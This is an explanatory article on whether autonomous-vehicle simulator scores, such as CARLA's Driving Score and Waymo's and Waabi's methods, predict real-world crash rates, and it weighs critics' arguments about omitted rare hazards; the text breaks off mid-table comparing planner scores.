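# How well closed-loop simulator scores predicted real autonomous vehicle safety

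## Simulator scores, road measures and what it means for one to predict the other

An autonomous vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver, at least on some roads and in some weather. Its driving system is the software and hardware that do this, and the planner is the part of that system that chooses the path. Developers define the system's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it should work.

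Developers test driving systems on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulators. A simulator lets them repeat a dangerous scene many times without hurting anyone. The results are scores, failure rates or predicted numbers of crashes, but regulators and passengers want to know how often the vehicle will crash on real streets. Predictive validity is how closely a test result agrees with the later real-world outcome it is meant to predict.

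### One merge, tested two ways

A human driver once joined a motorway from a slip road in a car that recorded its camera footage. The driver eased off, let a lorry go by and moved in about thirty metres behind it.

In open-loop evaluation, engineers give the planner the recording up to the start of the merge and have it plan a path for the next few seconds. They then compare that path with the one the human drove, often using the average displacement error, which is the mean distance in metres between the two paths. If the planner proposes a path half a metre too far left and a little too fast, the test records the error, but the plan is never carried out, so the car in the next recorded frame is still where the human drove it.

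In closed-loop simulation, the simulator moves the car a fraction of a second along the proposed path, updates the scene and runs the planner again, usually ten or more times a second. The half-metre error is now the starting point for the next decision. The gap to the lorry is shorter than it should be, so the planner has to brake, and if it brakes late the gap shrinks further. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) calls this build-up compounding errors and points out that open-loop tests never check whether a driving system can recover once it has drifted. Open-loop evaluation can also be too harsh. A planner that proposes a safe merge ahead of the lorry gets a large displacement error just because the human driver chose to wait.

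### Kinds of simulator

Artists and engineers build some simulators by hand as synthetic worlds. The best known in research is CARLA, an open-source simulator whose developers also run a public leaderboard. Entrants' driving systems follow set routes through CARLA's freeways, city streets, residential districts and countryside, in daylight, rain, fog and darkness, and meet staged situations such as lane merges, roundabouts and approaching emergency vehicles. Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs on CARLA, uses 220 short routes with 44 kinds of interactive scenario. A synthetic world lets the tester stage any situation, such as a lorry braking hard halfway through a merge, but the images are computer graphics and the lorry's behaviour depends on a programmer's assumptions about how lorries drive.

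Log replay starts from a recorded drive instead, and the other road users either repeat the recording or react to the car under test. Suppose the planner pulls out a second earlier than the human did. If the traffic repeats the recording, a van coming up behind will hit the test car, and the simulator will log a crash that a real van driver would have avoided by easing off the accelerator. Reactive traffic removes that artefact but can introduce another, since the simulated van driver follows a simple rule and may give way more dependably than people do. Cao and colleagues used the Intelligent Driver Model for this, a formula that keeps each vehicle a sensible distance behind the one in front, while pedestrians in their simulation still repeated the recording. Many replay simulators also work only with the positions of vehicles on a map, so they can test a planner but not whether the cameras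 would have detected those vehicles.

To fill that gap, researchers rebuild scenes from camera data. One technique, 3D Gaussian Splatting, fits many small translucent blobs of colour to the recorded images until together they reproduce the scene. It can then draw the scene from viewpoints that the recording car never occupied. Cao and colleagues used it for a compromise they call pseudo-simulation. Before testing, they drew each scene from positions up to two metres to either side of the human driver's path and from points further back and further ahead. The planner plans first from the real images and then again from the prepared views. The views nearest to where its first plan would have taken it count most towards its score. For one comparison they used 244 real starting scenes and 4,164 synthetic ones. An earlier compromise, *NAVSIM*, simulates the planned path for a short time on a bird's-eye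 map and checks it for progress and near-collisions, but the traffic and the planner don't react to each other.

### The Driving Score

CARLA's main metric is the Driving Score. For each route,

Driving Score = R × P

where R is the percentage of the route that the car completed and P is a penalty that starts at 1 and falls with every infraction. The leaderboard then averages over all routes. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the penalties multiply: P shrinks by a factor of 0.50 for each collision with a pedestrian, 0.60 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a static object and 0.70 for each red light that the car runs.

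Suppose one car hits the lorry during the merge but still completes the route. It scores 100 × 0.60 = 60. Another car covers 60% of the same route without an infraction, then stops safely at the end of the slip road and never moves again because it can't identify a safe gap. It scores 60 × 1 = 60. On a real road, the crash and the stranded passenger would go into different records. Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes that a car finishes without any infraction, but this doesn't distinguish the two cars either, because both fail.

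Multiplied penalties also gave entrants a reason to stop early. Imagine a driving system that hits four vehicles per route, evenly spaced. If it finishes, it earns 100 × 0.60⁴, or about 13 points. If it gives up halfway, after two collisions, it earns 50 × 0.60² = 18. CARLA's organisers found that participants had worked this out and were looking for the best moment to stop, so in March 2025 they changed the formula. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty is

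P = 1 / (1 + sum of the coefficients of all infractions)

with a coefficient of 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle and 0.60 for a static object. The imaginary driving system now gets about 21 points for half the route and 26 for all of it, so it pays to keep going. The near-tie between the crash and the safe stop survives: one vehicle collision on a finished route gives 100 / 1.70, or 58.8.

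Bench2Drive still multiplies the Driving Score by 0.60 for each vehicle collision (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*). Researchers use it with two sets of rules. One lowers the score for slow driving, while the other reports slow driving separately and allows more time. Hydra-NeXt, a planner, scores 65.89 under the stricter rules and 73.86 under the looser ones, so anyone comparing Driving Scores has to know which rules produced them.

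### What the road measures count

A disengagement is an event in which the human driver or the system switches off automated driving during a test. For years California made companies report these events annually, along with the miles each test vehicle drove in autonomous mode. The rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered cases where the technology detected a failure and cases where safety required the test driver to take over at once. The reports therefore counted interventions, most of which reflected a judgement about what might have happened next. The state has since dropped the requirement. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explained in the *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report system failures instead, meaning malfunctions that stop the driving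 system from reliably doing its part of the driving and make the test driver step in.

Crash counts record harm, or at least contact. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, collects them under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A company must report a crash if automated driving was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, set off an airbag, led to a tow or did enough property damage. Companies do not have to report how far their vehicles drove, so crash rates cannot be calculated from these reports alone. A large fleet can report more crashes than a small one and still be safer per mile.

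Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its crashes and its rider-only miles, the miles its cars drive with no human driver inside. It sorts crashes by severity and compares each class with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Across all its cities, the benchmark is 3.77 crashes per million miles for crashes with any reported injury, 1.61 for crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and 0.21 for crashes in which the police recorded a serious injury or a death. The any-injury figure is adjusted upward because people do not report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. A company can therefore look better or worse against human drivers depending on the class of crash, and there is least data on serious crashes, which matter most.

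Recalls and permit decisions are less closely tied to the crash rate. A recall means that a manufacturer or regulator has found a safety defect that needs a remedy. It may follow one alarming crash or a long pattern of small ones. Permits reflect a regulator's judgement of the company as well as the vehicle. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to deploy commercially. Cars need 50,000 test miles at each testing stage, and the company must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the driving system is acceptably safe for its stated use. The department can also restrict a fleet's size, area, speed or permitted weather. It can do this after a single incident, so a restriction may come without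 any measurable change in the crash rate.

### Three meanings of "predict"

A developer who claims that simulation predicts road safety may mean that it ranks driving systems correctly, so that if system A scores better than system B in the simulator, A will also crash less on the road. A correct ranking is enough for an engineer who must choose between two versions of the software.

A much stronger claim is that the simulator predicts the crash rate itself. For example, it might predict 0.2 serious crashes per million miles, and the rate later measured on the road would be close to 0.2. Comparing a driving system with human drivers before release requires this kind of prediction, because the human benchmark is also a rate.

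The claim can also be about particular failures. For example, the planner may misjudge the length of a lorry with a trailer in simulation and later make the same mistake in traffic. Engineers need to identify specific failures like this to fix them.

A simulator can correctly predict how driving systems rank, how often they crash or what kinds of crashes they have without predicting the other two. Suppose it predicts 1, 2 and 3 crashes per million miles for three systems, and on the road they have 10, 20 and 30. The ranking is correct, but every predicted rate is ten times too low. Or suppose it predicts two crashes per million miles, all during merges, and the system does have two per million on the road, but all with cyclists at junctions. Developers who relied on that prediction would have the right crash rate but would work on merging and leave the fault that injures people unfixed.

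Researchers usually measure agreement with a correlation coefficient, a number from -1 to 1. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points fit a straight line when each system's result on one test is plotted against its result on another. Its square, R², is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, compares only the order of the results, with 1 meaning the same order and -1 the reverse. If five driving systems have simulated crash rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and road crash rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50, the rank correlation is 1, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.74 because the fifth system's road rate is far above the line through the other four.

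Small samples make both correlations unstable. If two neighbours swap places in a list of three systems, the rank correlation falls from 1 to 0.5; in a list of eight it falls only to 0.98. Wang and colleagues used eight planners and Cao and colleagues used 83, and both groups compared one artificial test with another. Both correlations would be perfect even if every road rate were ten times the simulated one, so a high value is evidence about ranking but doesn't show that the simulated rates are accurate. A correlation with real crashes would also need several driving systems with long driverless records on similar roads.

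### Why proof on the road is slow

One could skip simulation and just count crashes. The trouble is how rare the worst ones are. Suppose a vehicle has a chance F of a failure in each mile and the miles are independent. The chance that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than F, we ask which F would make such a clean run happen only 5% of the time:

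(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − F) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small F, ln(1 − F) is very nearly −F, so F is about 3/n. After n trials with no failure, the failure rate is probably no higher than 3/n.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the exact version of this calculation to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about twelve and a half years. This was the easiest of the tests they considered.

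| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, given no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

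A single death during the test raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The human death rate used for comparison also changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first row of the table. The two are only loosely comparable, because RAND's figure assumes no deaths and an unchanging driving system, while developers keep updating their software. RAND's human rate also covers all types of vehicles and roads, whereas Waymo's benchmarks leave out freeways. Less severe crashes require far fewer miles. By the 3/n rule, 0.8 million miles without an injury crash would be enough to match Waymo's any-injury benchmark, and about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash would match its serious-injury benchmark. California's 50,000 test miles,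 if free of injury crashes, would show only that the rate is probably below 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human benchmark. Those miles can expose gross faults, but the argument that the car is safe has to come from other parts of the safety case.

### From benchmark to crash rate

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers needed other methods alongside road testing, simulation among them, and warned that some uncertainty would remain even so. A simulator can certainly supply the trials. Three million simulated merges without a crash put the chance of a crash at no more than about one in a million per merge, by the same 3/n rule. But that bound applies to simulated merges. To reach a crash rate on the road, one has to add up over all the kinds of scene that a car meets:

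crashes per mile = sum of (how often each scene occurs per mile × chance of a crash in that scene)

If a car merges behind a lorry once every 20 miles and one in a million of these merges ends in a crash in simulation, they add 0.05 crashes per million miles to the predicted rate. If real lorries brake harder than simulated ones and the true chance is five in a million, the merges add 0.25 to the real rate. The predicted rate leaves out any scene that nobody thought to simulate.

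An inference from a benchmark score to a crash rate therefore depends on a chain of conditions:

- The score reflects how the planner drives, and not a quirk of the scoring rule or a lucky run.
- Other benchmarks, with different scenes and different simulated traffic, give much the same verdict.
- The physical car, with real cameras, tyres and brakes, does what the simulated car did.
- The simulated scenes, rare ones included, occur about as often as they do in the operational design domain, and other road users behave in them roughly as people do.
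- Simulated failures turn into real crashes, of each severity, at the predicted rate, and the software on the road is still the software that went through the test.

Errors along the chain can multiply. If merges are twice as common and three times as dangerous as the developer assumed, the predicted crash rate from merges is one-sixth of the real one. Errors can also cancel, so that the predicted total is correct but engineers spend their time on the wrong scenes.

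## Three views of what a simulator score can show

Developers and their critics disagree about how many of these conditions a simulator can help meet. Some developers hold that simulation can show a driving system is safe before it carries a passenger, if engineers have first checked the simulator against reality. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Missy Cummings, a professor of engineering who has advised NHTSA on safety, argue that simulation is good at finding faults but that a car can pass every simulated test and still be unsafe. Others treat a simulated crash rate as an estimate that they want to correct against road data and weigh with other evidence in a safety case.

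Few people hold only one of these positions. Waymo (2020) described an elaborate method for predicting crashes in simulation but rejected simulation alone as grounds for a launch in the same document. Koopman, the best-known critic, helped write a standard for safety cases.

### The case for proof before release

A developer who waits for road evidence has to expose the public to the risk being assessed. Raquel Urtasun, who runs the driverless lorry company Waabi, points out in *Simulator realism* (2025) that severe crashes are too rare to wait for, and that staging them would be unethical and often impossible. If simulation can't supply the evidence, it is hard to see what else could before release.

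To support this claim, a developer needs a way to turn simulated driving into a crash rate, a reason to believe the simulated car drives like the real one, and enough simulated crashes to estimate that rate. Waymo, Waabi and a group at the University of Michigan have each worked on one of these problems.

### Waymo's simulated deployments

By September 2020 Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles in self-driving mode, but only 74,000 of them without a human driver, far too few for a comparison with human crash rates. Waymo therefore estimated the driverless crash rate through what it called simulated deployments, which Nick Webb, Daniel Smith and their co-authors explained in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*. The aim was to find out how a particular version of the software would perform without a human driver in a particular operational design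 domain.

Waymo obtained the drives in two ways. In the cheaper one, engineers replayed old recordings with the new software in control from start to finish, which any developer at the company could do on a large scale. In the other, the new software drove a real car on public roads with a trained operator on board, and engineers simulated only what would have happened if the operator had not taken over, which is called counterfactual simulation. Waymo considered this second method highly credible because the software under test drove the car for nearly all of the distance.

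Suppose the car is merging and doesn't slow down as the lorry ahead brakes. The operator takes the wheel and avoids a crash. Engineers later simulate what would have happened from that moment if the software had stayed in control. They also have to model the people around the car, because the driver of a van behind may or may not brake in time. Waymo used some models with a single typical human response and others with a range of responses. If the simulated car hits the lorry, engineers estimate how severe the crash would have been.

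Suppose safety drivers take over 200 times in a million miles, and three of those incidents end in a crash when engineers replay them in simulation. The predicted rate is three crashes per million miles, which engineers can break down by severity and compare with the rate for human drivers. Waymo gave most weight to the most severe crashes. It rejected a driving test as a benchmark because the test covers only basic skills in normal traffic, and it considered outperforming drunk or drowsy drivers too low a standard. It aimed to match the record of a competent, careful driver in similar conditions. Before a launch, it considered the predicted crash rates together with completed trips, obedience to traffic rules and the results of its other safety work. If it approved the launch, it began with a small area and few cars.

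The result is a prediction of the crash rate for one version of the software in one place, made before anyone rides without a driver, and later crashes can prove it wrong. Its weak points are the two models of human behaviour. Waymo acknowledged a fair degree of uncertainty about both how people would have reacted to its cars and how often comparable human drivers crash. In the imaginary million miles, if real van drivers brake a little later than the simulated ones, two more takeovers might have ended in crashes, which would make the true rate five crashes per million miles.

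### Waabi's realism score

Counterfactual simulation also assumes that the simulated car drives like the real one. Urtasun proposed a way to measure how closely it does. In her account, a basic simulator can catch bugs in new software, a more realistic one can reveal where the driving system will fail, and only the most realistic can supply evidence for a safety case. Showing that the simulated and real vehicles brake hard equally often isn't enough for a safety case, because the simulated one might brake for pedestrians who aren't there and the real one for scraps of tyre on a motorway.

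Waabi therefore compares drives one at a time. Its engineers record a real drive and rebuild the scene in their simulator, Waabi World, with the same road, weather, light and traffic. The simulation starts from this copy and then runs in closed loop with the same version of the software that drove the real lorry. The engineers measure how far the simulated path strays from the real one:

Realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

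In March 2025 Waabi announced a simulator realism score of 99.7%. Urtasun mentions "extensive paired tests" without saying how many. Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* reports that the company runs many thousands of snippets, each about 20 seconds long. Waabi did the measuring itself and, as the University of Toronto's *Waabi develops realism metric to gauge reliability of autonomous vehicle simulators* notes, used its own metric. The five examples Urtasun published score between 99.0% and 99.8%. All five show ordinary motorway manoeuvres, and none is a near-crash. The lorry moves over for a vehicle on the hard shoulder, takes an exit, lets other vehicles merge, passes a slow lorry and changes lanes for merging traffic.

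Urtasun told Tech Brew (2025) that if the real and simulated lorries do the same thing across a great many situations that reflect reality, the company has basically proved that there is "no difference between the real world and simulation". In her view, it can then do less of its safety testing on the road.

The score does address one condition in the chain, that the physical car does what the simulated car did. But an average can hide the errors that matter. A lorry at 90 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 20 seconds. Urtasun's article doesn't define "relative distance", but if Waabi divides the error by the distance travelled, 0.3% is 1.5 metres. That error may be harmless along the lane, but sideways it would put the lorry across the line. A thousand snippets would also average 99.7% if 997 matched the real drive perfectly and three didn't match at all, and those three might be the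 emergencies. *Exiting the Simulation* (Chakra, 2022), a survey of driving simulators, warns that small errors in perception can lead to catastrophic failures in planning and control.

Emergencies are also the hardest scenes to pair with real recordings, because few exist. Waabi has since developed a partial remedy, in which a real lorry on a test track reacts to simulated hazards. Waabi's example is a virtual drunk driver who comes at the lorry head-on. The lorry's brakes and tyres are real, but the drunk driver's behaviour still comes from a model.

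### Making crashes common and then discounting them

Crashes would be as rare in a perfectly realistic simulator as they are on the road, so it would simulate uneventful driving nearly all the time. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by making dangerous events common and then correcting the result for their increased frequency.

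Suppose a lorry brakes hard in one merge out of 10,000. A tester makes it brake hard in one out of ten, which is a thousand times too often, so each crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. In 10,000 simulated merges, the lorry brakes hard 1,000 times and the car hits it 50 times. Dividing the raw rate of 50 crashes in 10,000 merges by 1,000 gives a corrected rate of five per million. To see 50 such crashes in ordinary simulated traffic, the tester would have needed ten million merges.

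In general, let P(x) be the probability that a sequence of events x happens in ordinary traffic and q(x) the probability that it happens in the test. After n runs,

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × sum of P(x)/q(x) over all runs that end in a crash

Statisticians call this importance sampling. On average, it produces the same result as testing in ordinary simulated traffic, as long as every crash that could happen in that traffic can also happen in the test.

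The difficulty is choosing which vehicle should do something dangerous and when, because a car that cuts in at a random moment usually causes no trouble. Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to train a neural network to make this choice. They rewarded it for making the final estimate less uncertain, not simply for causing crashes. Most moments of driving teach the network nothing, so they removed those moments from the training data, discarding 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment. In the finished test, the surrounding vehicles behave normally nearly all the time, and occasionally one makes a dangerous move with a known probability.

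To check the method, the researchers ran a simulated car along 400 metres of two-lane motorway 234 million times in ordinary traffic. It crashed about 37 times, or 1.58 times per ten million runs. In 3.15 million runs with the trained traffic, it crashed about 10,000 times, or 3.21 times per thousand runs. After the researchers weighted these crashes, the rates for each type of crash and the severities matched those from ordinary traffic to within the precision of the test. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million runs in ordinary traffic and 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer.

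The researchers then put a real car, a Lincoln with open-source driving software, on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. Reaching the same precision took 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. Ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. Michigan Engineering (2023), the university's own account, stresses how much cheaper this makes testing.

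This is a strong answer to the objection that nobody can drive hundreds of millions of miles for every software update, because a developer could do 91,000 short runs for each release. The same trained traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second simulated driving system without adjustment.

Feng and colleagues call their estimate "unbiased", meaning only that its expected value equals that of the ordinary simulated traffic. They built that traffic from recorded human driving and argue that it therefore represents the real world. The method depends on this assumption, and the experiments don't test it. Engineers sometimes describe a driving scene in six layers, and the researchers say they covered mainly two, the shape of the road and the objects moving on it. The other four are signs and traffic rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, weather, and digital information. An event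 that never occurs in the ordinary simulated traffic has a probability P(x) of zero, so even if a tester stages it and the car crashes every time, those crashes get a weight of zero.

### The hazards that the simulator omits

Koopman's main objection concerns rare events. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, accept that a simulator can save a great deal of waiting by producing known rare events on demand, but even with a perfect simulator, someone has to know which events to simulate. They argue that simulation doesn't reduce the number of road miles needed to discover rare events, but does let developers collect many of those miles in ordinary cars with human drivers.

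For example, a simulator might model hazards that cause 1 crash per million miles, omit hazards that cause 3, and be perfect in every other respect. It would predict 1 crash per million miles when the true rate is 4. Longer testing wouldn't correct the error. After ten billion simulated miles, the developer would have about 10,000 crashes and know the modelled rate to within 2%, but the prediction would still be a quarter of the true rate. If human drivers on the same roads have 2 crashes per million miles, the car would appear to crash half as often as they do when it actually crashes twice as often.

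Next, the developer uses the simulator to improve the software and eliminates nine-tenths of the modelled crashes.

| Crashes per million miles | Predicted by the simulator | From omitted hazards | True rate | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| After the improvement | 0.1 | 3 | 3.1 | 2 |

The simulated rate has fallen by 90%, from 1 crash per million miles to 0.1, and the true rate by about 22%, from 4 to 3.1. Critics of simulated proof still want developers to simulate because this is a real gain. But the true rate has gone from 4 times the simulated rate to 31 times. Omitting hazards can also make a simulator rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose a rival system had 1.5 crashes per million miles from modelled hazards and 1 from omitted hazards. Before the improvement, the rival would have looked worse in simulation, at 1.5 crashes against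 1, although it was safer on the road, at 2.5 against 4.

The 3 in this example is invented, and the argument is weak if the real figure is 0.03. Koopman expects a large figure because of what statisticians call a heavy tail. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he argues that driving involves a huge number of hazards that are each too rare to appear in the data but together pose a risk too large to ignore. He compares severe crashes with the grand prize in the American lottery Powerball, which about one ticket in 292 million wins, so someone who studies a million tickets will almost certainly never see a winner.

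If there were 10,000 different hazards, each causing one crash per billion miles, together they would cause 10 crashes per million miles. A developer who drove a million miles would encounter about ten of them, and fixing all ten would remove a thousandth of the risk. After 100 million miles, about 90% of the hazards would still not have turned up.

Many rare hazards are unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. Koopman describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the person is a pedestrian, and the car should stop, let them cross and drive on. If the pole is loose, the person is a construction worker, and the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow".

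Cummings makes a related argument about perception in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She notes that a car can drive differently on the same street at different hours, possibly because the sun is at a different angle. Since engineers can't model every possibility, she expects failures to be hard to predict and wants cars tested in simulation "but predominantly in the real world".

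Defenders of simulation have a partial answer in *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a simulator that builds on the Michigan work and doesn't depend on a fixed list of scenarios. The simulated traffic reacts to the car and repeatedly tests it, and several unlikely events can occur in a row in a single drive. Testers can therefore find dangerous sequences that nobody scripted and that affect only the car under test.

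Searching through the movements of vehicles should reduce the omitted share, because it may find combinations that no engineer had imagined, such as a slow lorry, a car cutting in and a sudden stop. But the search won't produce a hand-held stop sign if the simulator contains none. Even after an engineer adds one, someone still has to find out how often cars meet such signs, because the weighting depends on that frequency.

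### New software and old evidence

Critics also ask how long safety evidence stays valid. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Koopman argued in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the fault was old, the company had either not known about it or not acted on it, and if it was new, the earlier safe miles were driven with different software and had not predicted how the cars would behave around school buses.

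This argument counts against road evidence more than simulation. A developer can put new software through the whole simulated test overnight, but can't repeat 100 million road miles. However, the check of the simulator against real driving may not carry over to new software. Waabi compared real and simulated drives under the same software release. A later release might react to some detail of the camera image that the earlier one ignored and that the simulator gets wrong.

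In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) rated driverless cars on NASA's 1-to-9 scale for new technology. A prototype that works in a "relevant" environment is at level 6. To reach level 7, she argues, a technology must work in its final form in a realistic environment. She put driverless cars at level 6, partly because they couldn't yet operate reliably in rain and snow and partly because they had no final form. Whenever a company installs a new lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, its engineers have to recalibrate and retrain the software that depends on it.

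Her cautionary example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Versions of the 737 had been flying for more than fifty years, which put the airframe at level 9. The new control software was probably at level 5 or 6, and the aircraft as a whole was only as mature as its least mature part. Waymo's 271 million rider-only miles have made her rating of driverless cars out of date, at least in the cities where the company operates. They don't refute her point about updates, because many versions of the software drove those miles.

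Moving a fleet to another city can have much the same effect as a software update. Even though the software is the same, the old evidence comes from streets where it no longer drives. Cummings gives the example of a fleet that has learned to detect one city's buses and then moves to a city with different ones.

### Tests that lose their value with use

Koopman, Kane and Black also warn against fixing faults and rerunning the same simulation until the car passes. When software passes a set of tests after many repairs, its remaining bugs are mostly ones those tests can't find. Software testers call this the pesticide paradox, because the insects left in a field after repeated spraying are mostly ones the spray doesn't kill. A developer who repairs a fault therefore needs new scenarios to check the repair.

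The table above shows the same effect. A simulated rate of 0.1 mainly reflects how much work the developer has put into the modelled hazards, since almost all of the remaining risk comes from hazards the simulator does not model. Entrants in the CARLA competition even looked for the best moment to stop driving, because that raised the score without making the car any safer.

Developers can guard against overfitting by reserving some scenarios and using them only once. If the car does well in the familiar scenarios and badly in the reserved ones, the developer has tuned it too closely to the test. The method works well for this purpose, but the reserved scenarios come from the same simulator, so they also lack any hazards that the simulator omits.

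Koopman asks whether developers can catch enough rare hazards for people to accept the rest. If he required them to catch every hazard, the argument from omitted hazards would count against any finite test, on the road or in a simulator. He thinks catching enough of them is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all, and that robotaxis meanwhile need remote human assistants to help with situations they can't handle.

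### One input to a safety case

A safety case brings together the different kinds of evidence needed to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, compare the standards that car makers use. Under ISO 26262, a general standard for road vehicles, engineers tend to reduce the risk of one hazard at a time until it is reasonable, and they need not add up the risks that remain. This is a serious gap if driving has a heavy tail, because 10,000 hazards could each pass and together still cause 10 crashes per million miles. UL 4600, the standard for autonomous vehicles that Koopman helped to write, concerns the risk of the vehicle as a whole and strongly recommends adding up the remaining risks.

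In a safety case, simulation supports particular claims, such as that the car merges safely behind lorries. Three million simulated merges without a crash support that claim only if the real brakes perform like the simulated ones, real lorries brake as hard and as often as the simulated ones, and the software hasn't changed since the test. Engineers can check the brakes on a track and the lorries in road recordings. If real lorries turn out to brake harder than the simulated ones, it is clear which part of the argument has lost its support.

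Waymo used closed courses to check that the simulated car braked like the real one. It argued that simulation can reach a scale that real driving can't, but without the same credibility. MITRE's *Advancing the Use of Simulation in ADS Safety Assurance* (2024) gives simulation a crucial role in assessing the safety of automated driving systems (ADS) because road tests are themselves dangerous. *Realism Constructs for ADS Simulation Testing* holds that the gap between simulation and reality makes it hard to build a sufficient case from simulation alone.

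Calibration separates this approach from a plain list of tests. Suppose the developer in the worked example releases a small fleet before making any improvement. The simulator predicts one crash in the first million miles, and the fleet has four. If the prediction were right, four or more crashes would happen only about 2% of the time, so the developer has good reason to think the simulator underestimates the crash rate. A million miles is a modest distance for a commercial fleet. Sim2Val, a statistical method, goes further by using the correlation between paired simulated and real tests to extract more information from each road mile.

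Calibration also has limits. The same test takes 100 million miles for a kind of crash that the simulator predicts once per 100 million miles. Developers can therefore check their predictions of minor crashes fairly soon, but they have to assume for a long time that the simulator's errors are similar in size for deaths. They also can't keep multiplying the simulated rate by four, because after the improvement in the table, that would give 0.4 crashes per million miles when the true rate is 3.1. They have to find out which hazards are missing and add them to the simulator.

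Calibration also exposes passengers and other road users to the car before anyone knows whether the prediction holds. To limit this risk, Waymo started with a small deployment, monitored it closely and kept engineers on call around the clock who could take all or part of the fleet off the road.

Safety cases are open to abuse. Koopman and Widen point out that under UL 4600, whoever writes the case also defines what "safe" means, so a long and orderly document can rest on a lenient definition. But a safety case can also address harms that crash rates don't measure. A car that stops whenever it is unsure may rarely crash but still delay a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis.

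### What the driving record can settle

Each of these views implies something different about the record, so evidence can help decide between them. The disagreement depends on five questions of fact.

1. **Do different benchmarks and simulators rank driving systems in the same order?** If two of them disagree, at least one ranks the systems wrongly for the road, and a developer needs a reason to trust the other. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because both may omit the same hazards.
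2. **Does the physical car do what the simulated car did?** Urtasun's argument requires this to hold in emergencies as well as in routine lane changes. If it holds only for routine driving, simulation can still catch bugs, but its crash rates are doubtful.
3. **Do disengagements measure safety?** Anyone who wants to calibrate a simulator needs a road measure that accumulates faster than serious crashes. Disengagements are frequent, and counterfactual simulation begins with them, but they are useful for calibration only if they rise and fall with the danger.
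4. **Did later crash rates match the simulated predictions?** Waymo's method implies that they should, at each level of severity. The argument from omitted hazards implies that real crashes will outnumber predicted ones, and by a wider margin the longer a developer has tuned the software in the same simulator.
5. **What caused the failures that did happen on the road?** The cause may have been a hazard that nobody had simulated, which would support Koopman. It may have been a familiar hazard that the simulator reproduced badly, which better realism could fix. Or an update may have introduced the fault, in which case the developer needed to test again before releasing it.

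## Whether different benchmarks and simulators rank driving systems alike

Developers would save a lot of computing if a simpler test ranked planners in the same order as a full simulation. Open-loop evaluation takes the least computing, and researchers have compared it with closed-loop driving since at least 2018, first in CARLA and later in simulators built from recorded drives.

### Distance from the human path

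Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 neural networks to steer from camera images in CARLA. They measured each network's average squared steering error on recorded drives, then had it drive 25 trips in a town and weather it had not trained on. Even among the better half of the networks, the correlation between steering error and completed trips had a magnitude of only 0.39. Of two networks with similar average errors, one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one. The second network made a brief, large mistake in a turn that was not apparent from its average error.

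*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that planners with high open-loop scores tended to score poorly in closed-loop tests in nuPlan, a log-replay simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the traffic in these closed-loop tests reacts to the car.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
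|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
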